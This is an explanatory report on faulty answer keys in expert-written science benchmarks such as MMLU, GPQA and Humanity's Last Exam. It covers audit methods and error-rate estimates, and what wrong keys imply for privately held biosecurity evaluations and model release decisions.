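# Wrong Answer Keys in Expert-Written Science Tests, and What They Imply for Unpublished Biosecurity Questions

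## Answer keys, expert-written tests and why some biology questions are withheld

An answer key is the list of answers that a test's makers treat as correct. Researchers and companies measure what AI models know about science largely with tests that have answer keys, called benchmarks. A program puts several hundred or several thousand questions to a model, compares each reply with the key, and reports the share that match. Specialists write most of the harder benchmarks, but audits of public ones have found that a substantial share of the answers in the keys are wrong or open to dispute, with some of the highest rates in biology. Tests of whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon also have keys, but their makers often keep the questions private, so outside readers cannot audit them.

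Suppose students in an introductory laboratory course take a 50-question test, and one question is by what factor a technician dilutes a yeast culture when she adds 1 mL of it to 9 mL of sterile water. The mixture has a volume of 10 mL, so the correct answer is 10. But the question's writer forgot that the culture is part of the mixture, compared the two volumes, and entered 9 in the answer key. A model that answers all 50 questions correctly would lose a mark here and score 98%, while a model that makes the writer's mistake and answers the other 49 correctly would score 100%.

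### Faults that look alike in a list of scores

An *item* is a question, its *key* (the answer used for marking) and any written explanation. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of very hard academic questions, required all three from every contributor, along with a name and an institution. An item has a *key error* when its key is wrong, so that a correct answer loses the mark. The yeast item has a key error that changing one number would fix.

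The question could instead ask how much water turns 1 mL of culture into a 1:10 dilution. Some laboratories read 1:10 as one part in ten, which gives 9 mL, and others as one part to ten parts, which gives 10 mL. This is an *ambiguous item*, a question whose wording allows more than one defensible answer. A key of 9 mL is not wrong, so the fix is to rewrite the question. Troubleshooting questions are prone to this fault because a failed experiment usually has several possible causes. For *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) had biologists plant a mistake in a laboratory protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, and ask which mistake would explain a given bad result. The biologists were told to choose a mistake with an unambiguous effect.

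A *disputed item* is a test question whose keyed answer qualified experts disagree about after looking at the evidence. "How many species of giraffe are there?" is clear enough, but different zoologists have answered one, three and four. More careful checking can't settle which answer belongs in the key, so the test's makers can either drop the item or accept several answers. An auditor who counts it as a key error is taking a side in the zoologists' disagreement.

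In a *grader error*, the key is right but the marking is wrong. If the key to the yeast question is 10 and the model replies "tenfold", a program that looks for the characters "10" gives no mark. Phan and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a second language model do the marking, allowing for equivalent forms such as a decimal in place of a fraction. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records that two of the models tested sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so Meta had a language model extract the intended choice before scoring.

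Some faults fit none of these descriptions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. The researchers accidentally left a request out of the participants' instructions for one long task. Three of the ten marking criteria depended on that request, so the researchers had to mark participants on the other seven.

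An auditor typically starts from items where a strong model's answer differs from the key. The difference could come from any of the faults above or from a mistake by the model. Finding the cause requires *adjudication*, a procedure for settling disagreements between reviewers, often with a reply from the item's author. If the auditor skips this step and counts all suspect items together, the total may be high, but readers cannot tell how many correct answers lost marks, and the test's makers cannot tell whether to correct keys, rewrite questions or repair the marking program.

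### The tests

The oldest relevant test is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, covering 57 subjects, from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing examination. The quality of its answer keys therefore depends heavily on those sources. By early 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, and test makers had turned to specialists for harder questions.

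GPQA has 448 four-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists score 65%, while skilled people from outside the field score only 34%, even with more than half an hour per question and full access to the web. The commonly used subset, GPQA Diamond, consists of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

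Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for a $500,000 prize fund. Phan and colleagues used *model filtering*, which keeps a submission only if current AI models' answers do not match its key. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went on to human reviewers. About three quarters of the final set require a short exact answer instead of a choice from a list. The organisers banned content related to weapons of mass destruction.

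LAB-Bench (2024) covers practical biology skills: finding a result in the literature, reading a figure, spotting the fault in a protocol and working with DNA sequences. All its questions are multiple-choice. Its successor, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks and mostly asks for free-form answers. Some of the newer tasks have no fixed answer key. One example is designing primers, which are short DNA strands that mark the stretch a reaction will copy. Many designs can be valid, so Laurent and colleagues wrote programs that simulate the reaction with the model's primers and check the product.

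WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the public test that comes closest to the dangerous material. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published about four thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover knowledge that precedes or borders on hazardous knowledge, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

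The private tests come mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and from AI developers. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, made with the Center for AI Safety, covers practical troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and Molecular Biology Capabilities Test do the same for other parts of biology. All three use a *multiple-response format*, in which the test-taker sees a list of statements (four to ten in the version that Zhang and colleagues ran) and earns the mark only by picking every true one and no false ones. Meta gives *expert baselines*, the scores of human specialists marked with the same keys, of 22% on the virology test, 31% on the pathogen test and 33% on the molecular biology test. Meta has also built two tests, the BioKnowledge Proxy and the BioProtocol Proxy, with a contractor and outside experts. These use lower-risk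 organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

### Who can see the questions

Secrecy comes in degrees, and each degree leaves an outsider with a different amount to work with.

| What is open | Example | What an outsider can do about a suspect key |
|---|---|---|
| All questions and keys | MMLU, WMDP, LABBench2 | Work out the answer, compare it with the key, report the mistake |
| Questions without keys | Competitions that return only a score | Solve the questions again and compare solutions with other people's |
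| A sample | HLE, which has a further private set | Audit the sample and estimate the rest from it |
| Nothing in public, with access for chosen outsiders | SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test | Audit only with the makers' agreement |
| Nothing outside the company and its partners | Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy | Rely on the company's own checks |

Some test questions are neither fully public nor fully withheld. Anyone can run GPQA with the code on Inspect Evals' *GPQA* page, yet some researchers avoid reprinting its questions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) contains no GPQA questions, even in paraphrase, out of concern about leakage.

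The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, has written a rough policy for biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into what companies should publish, what they should share only within trusted networks such as government agencies and known researchers, and what they should keep private. Overall scores belong in the public tier, as does one example question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. Private sets of questions belong in the most restricted tier, though according to a footnote, sharing them through trusted networks may sometimes be worthwhile.

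The reason for secrecy particular to this subject is that publishing the questions could be dangerous. A question about how to fix a failed step in work with a dangerous organism, published with an expert-checked answer, is a short set of instructions. Li and colleagues built WMDP from related but less sensitive knowledge because a public collection of the truly sensitive questions would help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of what it calls attention hazards, where a report on how AI might be misused can give people the idea.

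Makers of tests on any subject also want to keep their items out of training data. Developers train models on web text, and a model that has already seen an item may repeat the answer from memory. If the key is wrong, a model that has memorized it gets credit that it would lose by answering correctly. People can also look items up. A few of the participants whom Zhang and colleagues recruited found HLE and LAB-Bench questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting HLE answers early. SecureBio says that one of its tests is not meant as training material and that the underlying data are kept separate from the developers of language models.

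These reasons do not justify the same amount of secrecy. The worry about training data fades once a test is retired, and its makers could then publish it, as examination boards publish past papers. Retiring a test does not make its hazardous questions safe, but not every question in a private test is hazardous. SecureBio writes that its question-and-answer tests range from general biology to the practical troubleshooting of agents that could be used as weapons. The case for keeping the general biology questions secret permanently is weak.

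When test questions are withheld, readers cannot report mistakes in them. After releasing HLE, Phan and colleagues held a public review period and invited corrections, which is possible only when people can see the questions. With a private test, even researchers who work with it every day may be unable to notice a wrong key. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the staff who collected participants' answers had no access to the keys, except those of the public HLE and LAB-Bench. This is good practice against bias, but it also meant that on the other tests they could not see when a correct answer was marked wrong.

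Private keys are not necessarily worse than public ones. SecureBio or Meta may check theirs with great care, but outsiders cannot know. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* reviewed the practice of eight AI companies and concluded that very little is known about the quality of most of these evaluations, apart from the publicly described tests. It suggested that the companies may be withholding details to limit hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's brief reports that some experts think a developer who claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability should disclose more than usual, because the result gives an attacker little to use and the claim needs outside review.

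### Who relies on the scores

The main users of these tests are the developers, who publish safety reports with new models. SecureBio says in its *2025 in Review* that all the frontier laboratories have cited its tests in such reports or in their risk frameworks. It also assesses models directly and publishes its scores for nine companies' models on a public dashboard. The British government's AI institute developed Inspect, the software Zhang and colleagues used to run their question tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, which includes disclosing how the results inform decisions.

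Some of those decisions are hard to reverse. Meta's Code World Model, which writes and reasons about computer code, scored no higher than three openly available models on public and private biology tests. Meta concluded that an open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe, and published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials in which novices planned with the help of Anthropic's models contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Unlike the tests above, which measure a model's answers to fixed questions, those trials measured people's work.

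Wrong keys can distort release decisions by making a model look safer than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a high score on WMDP does not show a model to be dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan, whereas a low score suggests that it lacks the knowledge altogether. A developer arguing that a model is safe relies on that inference from a low score, but wrong keys weaken it because a model can then score low while knowing the answers. Meta's argument is less vulnerable because it compares four models, and wrong keys that lowered all four scores equally would leave their order unchanged. If a rule requires safeguards above a fixed score, however, those same errors could keep a model below it.

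## Audits of MMLU and other public tests with biology questions

MMLU's questions and keys are public, so anyone can check them. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 5,700 questions by hand, 100 chosen at random from each of the test's 57 subjects, and released the results as the MMLU-Redux dataset. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have a fault of some kind. They found a fault in 57 of the 100 questions they checked in virology, the subject closest to biosecurity.

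### How the re-check of MMLU worked

The annotators, whom the paper calls experts, were fourteen of its own authors, who mostly work at universities and AI companies, with one at the UK Health Security Agency. They can't all have been specialists in subjects as far apart as virology, formal logic and US law, so they relied heavily on finding each question's source. They first searched the web for the exact question and its options. If they found a credible source, they looked at its answer but still had to decide whether to accept it. Otherwise they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites or from bodies such as the World Health Organization, and could mark a question that remained doubtful as needing more expertise.

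The annotators judged each question in a fixed order:

1. Is the question clear and complete? If not, the label is "unclear question".
2. Are the options clear and distinct? If not, "unclear options".
3. Is exactly one option correct? If not, either "no correct answer" or "several correct answers".
4. Is that option the one in the key? If not, "wrong key".

Each faulty question has only one label, for the first check it failed, so an unclear question may also have a wrong key that nobody counted. Only the last label is strictly a key error, but when no option is correct, the keyed option is also wrong.

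Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators for five subjects with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question had any fault was 0.95 in college chemistry but only 0.67 in virology. A second team would probably not have flagged exactly the same 57 virology questions, and some of them may be disputed.

The overall 6.49% weights each subject by its size in MMLU's main set of 14,042 questions. Professional law, the largest subject, therefore counts heavily, and the annotators flagged 18 out of 100 questions there. Law accounts for about 30% of the faulty questions in the estimate. Most of its flagged questions had several correct answers, and many law questions do not specify a jurisdiction. Wrong keys account for only 1.42 of the 6.49 percentage points.

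### The virology questions

The annotators read 100 of MMLU's 166 virology questions and found 57 faulty. Of those, 33 had a wrong key, 14 were unclear, 2 had unclear options, 4 had no correct answer and 4 had several correct answers. The rate of wrong keys is therefore 33%, or 37% if the questions with no correct answer are included. Quoting 57% as the rate of wrong keys overstates it by more than half. Sampling error matters less than usual because the annotators read most of the virology questions.

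One faulty question was about preventing Ebola outbreaks, and its keyed answer was to send the American army to West Africa. Other questions lacked context, such as which family of diseases they were about.

Most of the virology questions came from the student resources of a textbook, *Human Virology*. Many of the wrong keys belong to easy questions, such as picking the description of a pandemic, which a textbook author is unlikely to get wrong. Gema and colleagues therefore suspect that the mistakes were made in copying, which would make a key wrong even when the expert who wrote the question was right. They saw clearer signs of copying mistakes in college chemistry, where 21 of 100 keys were wrong. In some questions that ran over several lines, part of the question had become option A and the original option D was missing. Others had five options in the source, and whoever cut them to four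 had removed the correct one.

Other biology and medical subjects came out much better than virology:

| Subject (100 questions each) | No fault | Unclear question or options | No correct answer | Several correct answers | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 43 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 33 |
| Human sexuality | 83 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Human aging | 88 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High school biology | 95 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
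| College medicine | 96 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| College biology | 98 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anatomy | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MMLU's virology questions are faulty, probably because of how they were copied from one source. MMLU provides no evidence that biology questions as such have unreliable keys.

### Scores on the sound questions

In 2024, ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on MMLU's virology questions. On the 43 questions that the annotators judged sound, the same models scored between 86% and 93%. The original scores badly understated what these models knew about viruses.

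The order of the models also changed, but this result is weaker than it looks. Gema and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first, but the 16th place comes from a longer leaderboard and the first place from a comparison of only ten models. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth to first. First and last place differed by only three questions out of 43.

Removing faulty questions cannot explain some of the reported score changes. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% on all the questions to 43% on the sound ones. A model that scores 91% on 131 questions misses about 12, so it must answer at least 71 of the 83 sound ones correctly, or 86%. Two Gemini models' scores rose by amounts that are equally impossible. A scoring mistake seems the most likely explanation.

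In professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized the test. A simpler explanation is that the most common fault in both subjects was having several correct answers. The keyed answer to such a question is still correct, so a model can pick it without having seen the test.

The type of fault also mattered on MedQA, a test made of US medical licensing questions. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports votes by committees of three raters on which questions had wrong keys or missing information. Removing the questions with wrong keys changed the Med-Gemini model's score the most, while removing ambiguous questions or ones with missing information hardly changed it.

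### Tests that reuse MMLU's questions

Correcting a test does not correct other tests that have reused its questions. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reused the harder MMLU questions and added more wrong options to each, to make guessing less useful. Experts reviewed the questions and removed those they found to have incorrect answers or missing information, but Gema and colleagues found that some of the original errors remained.

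MMLU-Pro added answer options written by a language model, which introduced new faults. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that 10% of questions in MMLU and 22% in MMLU-Pro have an option marked wrong that is actually correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong keys from MMLU-Pro into later tests, whose makers had copied them unchanged.

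### GPQA

GPQA's makers expected faults in it from the start. Its lead author, David Rein, wrote in a post on an NYU site that he expected mistakes in up to about a third of all the questions the team had collected. He based this on the 65% that specialists scored on each other's questions. In a quarter of the cases where a specialist's answer differed from the key, the specialist later described having made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement with the key raises the figure to 74%. The other 26% is a mixture of wrong keys, unclear questions and mistakes that the specialists never noticed. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the adjustment to 74% as leaving out flawed questions, but Rein, who worked on the test, wrote that the specialists were at fault.

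The Diamond subset should be cleaner because both specialists matched the key on its questions, except for some where one of them had made a clear mistake. Two people can still agree with a wrong key, so Rein puts the share of sound Diamond questions between 74% and 100%. He guesses it is near the top of that range but says he has no measurement to support this.

Land and Bikel looked for wrong keys in Diamond and six other tests without asking specialists at all. They collected the answers of 114 models and fitted a curve to each question:

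P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

P is the probability that a model's answer matches the key, and θ is the model's general ability. *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, so P moves from *c* for very weak models to *d* for very strong ones. On a sound question, *d* should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better, meaning that better models were *less* likely to match the key.

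This method flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions in the analysis (3.6%) as possible errors, none of them confirmed. Across the other tests, a language model reviewed the flagged questions and judged 81% of them mislabelled or subjective. For GPQA, Land and Bikel assumed that the keys were right, because checking them takes specialist knowledge. The method can also miss a wrong key if strong models make the same mistake as the question writer or have memorized the key, because their answers will then match it.

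*Humanity's Last Hallucination*, a preprint by an independent researcher, puts GPQA's error rate much higher, at 26% or more. Current model scores make that rate hard to believe for the answer keys in GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. If 26 of every 100 keys were wrong, a model with that score would have to match the wrong key on at least 22 of those 26 questions. Memorizing the test could produce such a result, but a low rate of wrong keys is the simpler explanation. The preprint also counts missing parameters and writing mistakes as errors, and these need not make a key wrong.

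### LAB-Bench, WMDP and their neighbours

There appears to be no published audit of the keys in LAB-Bench or WMDP. Both are public, so nothing prevents one.

Model scores on LAB-Bench offer some indirect evidence of how common wrong keys are. Laurent and colleagues report that models have come close to the maximum on some parts of the test, so wrong keys cannot be common there unless models have memorized them. Scores on other parts, such as finding entries in biological databases, are still low, but a low score alone could result from either hard questions or wrong keys. The same models score 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2, a drop its makers attribute to more realistic tasks and free-form answers.

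The closest thing to an audit of WMDP is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested whether models could pick the keyed answers to WMDP's biology questions from the answer options alone. They did so more often than expected by chance, so the researchers removed the questions open to this shortcut and kept 868. Guessable questions can raise scores, but the test doesn't show whether the keys are right, because a guessable question can still have a correct key.

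Experts have checked several neighbouring tests:

- **BixBench**, a test of biological data analysis. According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), experts revised 17 questions in a subset called Verified-50. The revisions dealt with 24 separate problems, of which 21 were incomplete or ambiguous instructions. Only three were in the reference solutions, and two of those arose because the instructions had left room for interpretation.
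- **BioEVAL**, a bioengineering test. Reviewers for *BioEVAL* (2026) examined 40 questions, marked 19 for revision and 2 for removal, and left all 21 out of the scoring. The 40 seem to have included the 20 questions that models did worst on, so the rate of about half says little about the other questions.
- **A test on British public health guidance.** For *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), reviewers read a random sample of 800 questions and estimated that 5.5% of the full test was ambiguous or invalid, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 7.3%. In most of these cases a second option was as good as the keyed one.

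The public health figure is the most useful estimate of the three because the sample was large and random. In both that test and BixBench, ambiguity was a much bigger problem than plainly wrong keys.

### Whether a few per cent matters

Rein argues in the NYU post that people make too much of such faults. He writes that even a test with many mistakes can be useful, because models tend to learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the faulty keys. Scores remain informative until they approach the share of questions that are sound. This was a good defence of GPQA at its release, when GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond.

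Faults cluster by subject, so a test with a low average fault rate can still include a subject in which the score means very little. The MMLU-Redux annotators flagged 338 questions, and 170 of them came from seven of the 57 subjects. They found no faults in nine subjects. Wrong keys were even more concentrated, with 54 of the 107 in virology and college chemistry.

Virology makes up about 1% of MMLU, so its faulty questions can shift a model's overall score by less than one percentage point. Rein's argument therefore holds well for the overall score, but it fails for anyone interested in virology in particular, such as a biosecurity evaluator.

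The other reply is that models now make so few mistakes that faulty questions can distort their rankings. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on four widely used tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, faulty questions outnumbered the mistakes that leading models were reported to make. The Stanford AI Lab reports that when researchers revised GSM8K, where up to 5% of the questions were faulty, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

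Leading models are also close to the ceiling on the science tests. They had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, and an estimated 6.49% of its questions are faulty, which left little room for improvement. Epoch AI calls GPQA clearly saturated, and Vals AI says on its *GPQA Diamond* page, last updated in September 2026 with a top score of 95.45%, that it no longer runs the test on new models. On Artificial Analysis' list, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are one percentage point apart. That is about two of the 198 questions, fewer than the six whose keys Land and Bikel flagged as suspect.

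## Reviews of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA Diamond probably has wrong keys in only a few per cent of its questions. Estimates for HLE are much higher. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, estimated that 29% of the test's chemistry and biology answers conflict with published research. Phan and colleagues, who made the test, replied with an estimate of about 18% for a similar set of questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered only the biology and medicine questions they had not already accepted as sound, and judged 38.2% of those answers invalid. Much of the difference between these figures comes from what each group counted.

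### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in HLE. A language model agent that finds and reads papers compared the keyed answers and their explanations with the literature, and flagged 171 of the questions (53.3%). Specialists in biology and chemistry then judged a sample of 150. From this review, FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the questions, or about 93 of the 321, have keyed answers that conflict with the literature.

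The agent's flags cannot serve as an error rate, because an agent will flag some sound answers and miss some wrong ones. Expert judgements can correct for both mistakes:

*e* = *f* × *u* + (1 − *f*) × *m*

Here *e* is the share of all answers that are faulty, and *f* is the share that the agent flagged. *u* is the share of flagged answers that experts also reject, and *m* is the share of unflagged answers that they reject. With *f* at 0.533, *e* comes to 0.29 if experts reject 54% of the flagged answers and none of the unflagged ones, or if they reject 46% of the flagged answers and 10% of the unflagged ones. False alarms make up 46% of the flags in the first case and 54% in the second.

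FutureHouse gives its estimate as 29 ± 3.7% and calls the margin a 95% interval, but the margin looks too narrow. In a random sample of 150 with 29% faulty, the standard error is √(0.29 × 0.71 / 150), or 3.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from 22% to 36%. Correcting for the fact that the experts read almost half of the 321 questions narrows it to between 24% and 34%. FutureHouse also seems to have taken the 29% straight from the experts' sample, without using the agent's flags, because its margin equals that sample's standard error.

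FutureHouse had a stake in the result. It had tested its own agents on HLE, and faulty keys would give it an excuse for low scores. Jon Laurent and Albert Bou, two of the four people who wrote up the audit, also led the work on LABBench2, which competes with HLE as a test of biology. But FutureHouse published its reasoning on several questions, so readers can judge its reasoning on those.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit also produced a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. FutureHouse used both experts and its own tools to choose the set. Its agents may therefore have an advantage on this set, since questions on which they disagreed with the answer key were less likely to be included.

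The 29% is the share of answers that peer-reviewed work directly contradicts. FutureHouse's headline called these answers "likely wrong", and The Decoder described them as incorrect or misleading. None of these descriptions means the same as a key error, and FutureHouse's published examples include several kinds of fault.

### The ampule, the snakefly and oganesson

One HLE question asks for the beyond-use date of a single-dose ampule, meaning how long the drug remains usable after someone opens the ampule in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour. The question's writer cited the chapter on sterile preparations in the United States Pharmacopeia, the American book of drug standards, and insisted on the difference between "immediately" and "within an hour".

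FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit covers single-dose vials but not ampules. A vial has a stopper, but an ampule is a sealed glass container that stays open once its neck is snapped off. On this reading, the correct answer is to use the drug at once, and an independent expert agreed. If they are right, this is a key error in the strict sense, because the question is clear and the document it relies on contradicts the key.

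FutureHouse also found a likely source of the confusion, a slide on the website of California's pharmacy regulator. AI research tools often give the one-hour answer too, apparently from the same slide. An auditor who checked only questions where models' answers differ from the key could therefore miss this question.

Another question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The options are nectar, fungus, the pollen of one New Zealand tree, the leaves of a second, the aphids on a third, and two combinations of these. The answer key says nectar. According to the question writer's explanation, several papers report snakeflies feeding on nectar, and no snakefly has ever been found in New Zealand, which rules out the local plants and their aphids.

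FutureHouse could not find the papers. It found a study of stomach contents that reported aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. That is a good reason to doubt the explanation, but the answer key may still be right. A test-taker who knows that New Zealand has no snakeflies is left with nectar and fungus, and nectar is more plausible. The question is a disputed item in this report's terms unless somebody produces the missing papers or shows that they don't exist.

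The third example is the question of which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. Most chemists would probably say radon, but the answer key gives oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of this artificial element. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt whether it is noble, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out.

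The question is ambiguous. The keyed answer is defensible if "noble gas" means any element in the last column of the periodic table and a few short-lived atoms count as terrestrial matter, but it is wrong if these words have their ordinary meanings. FutureHouse picked the three questions as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common each fault is among the 29%.

### The organisers' reply

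Phan and colleagues revised their preprint in September 2025 in response to the audit. The final version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 under the names of the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a consortium of the contributors.

Both versions describe two rounds of checking before HLE's release, each on a sample of questions. When a reviewer reported a mistake, the reviewer, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The first round helped the organisers identify types of question that tended to contain mistakes, such as those that depended on rounded numbers or came from authors with few accepted submissions. They removed or revised similar questions throughout the test and then checked a fresh sample. Their final estimate was that experts disagree with 15.4%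 of the public set.

In the preprint, Phan and colleagues wrote that expert reviewers checked the questions in rounds of 300. In the *Nature* version, students from leading American universities solved the questions in full, in rounds of 200. Both versions give an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, which doesn't exactly match a share of either sample, since 31 out of 200 is 15.5% and 46 out of 300 is 15.3%. The organisers may have adjusted the raw count. If students did the solving, the term "expert disagreement" overstates their expertise.

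The organisers defend the 15.4% disagreement rate as normal for well-known datasets. The four they cite contain questions that people typed into Google, questions about pictures, conversations about short texts, and pairs of sentences to compare. Some disagreement about such material is unavoidable. HLE's rules required specific, unambiguous answers that specialists accept, so its rate should be lower than in those four.

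After the FutureHouse audit, the organisers also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, this time with several reviewers and a chance for each question's author to reply. The disagreement rate was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one reviewer's objection had been enough to count a question, so discussion cleared more than a quarter of the questions that had drawn an objection.

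The 25% is within sampling error of FutureHouse's 29%, and the organisers note that the two numbers and methods are close. Both sides therefore roughly agree on how often an expert objects to a key in these subjects, but they dispute how many of the objections are right.

An author's reply can improve the answer to that question, since the author may know a source that the reviewers don't. But authors also have reasons to defend their keys, because acceptance brought co-authorship of the paper and the best 550 questions won $500 or $5,000 each. This kind of discussion can only lower the rate, because the participants re-examine the questions that somebody objected to and not those that every reviewer passed by mistake.

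In the *Nature* version, the organisers give three reasons why outside audits can mislead. One is that a single reviewer often doesn't know enough. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the key. The drop from 25% to 18% supports this argument. But an obscure paper can also refute a key that several reviewers have accepted.

The organisers also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments. They allowed unpublished research because they wanted to test knowledge that nobody can look up. An auditor who searches the literature for such an answer may find nothing, and the snakefly example shows how easily a failed search can lead an auditor to judge the key wrong. But if only the contributor has seen the result, other specialists cannot confirm it either. Such a key is unverified, and there are no better grounds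 for counting it as right than for counting it as wrong.

The remaining reason concerns multiple-choice questions that ask for the most plausible of the listed options. Some outside reviewers looked for published support for an answer when they should have compared it with the alternatives. This is a fair criticism of how FutureHouse handled the snakefly question. But it cannot explain most of the objections unless they mainly concern multiple-choice questions, which make up only 24% of HLE. The ampule question, for example, lists no alternatives to compare with the answer in the key.

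### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba, including members of the group that develops its Qwen models, published a review of all 2,500 public questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the keyed answer and the explanation separately. Several AI models also made eight attempts at each question, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house reviewers then weighed the evidence and kept a question only if they had positive grounds to think that both the question and the answer were sound.

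In the second stage, two outside teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, keeping what each question tested the same. AI models generated further suggestions, and in-house experts chose one version or combined several. This stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Questions in subjects where correctness is harder to establish generally went into the uncertain group.

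Not all of the 1,832 questions that the team did not keep had wrong keys. Some were uncertain only because the team lacked the right specialist. Some of the revised ones had a fault only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring.

In biology and medicine, most of the problems were in the answers. More than 92% of the questions that the team did not keep were valid as questions, but 38.2% of their keyed answers were invalid and only about 3% were uncertain. In physics and engineering, the team was unsure about roughly two thirds or more of the answers. Among the revised questions, wrong answers made up 97.2% of the answer defects in biology and medicine, and the rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted answers. In chemistry, wrong answers made up about 70% of the answer defects.

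One of the corrected questions describes a patient with a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of most of the muscles that move the eye. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of nerve cells that runs through the brainstem. The new key places it in the midbrain, which contains the nucleus of the oculomotor nerve. A reader can determine which key is right from a neuroanatomy textbook.

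#### How the scores changed

Zhai and colleagues ran seven models on the original and the corrected questions, leaving out questions with images. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the key. The last column is our calculation from the paper's other figures, as explained below.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after | Unchanged questions (calculated) |
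|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | about 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | about 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | about 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | about 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 | about 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | about 31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | about 24 |

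The paper summarises the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the revised questions, though DeepSeek's overall gain in the table is 11.5 points. A question counts as revised if the team changed the question or the answer, not just the explanation. The models stayed in the same order, except that two that had been tied were now separated by a small gap.

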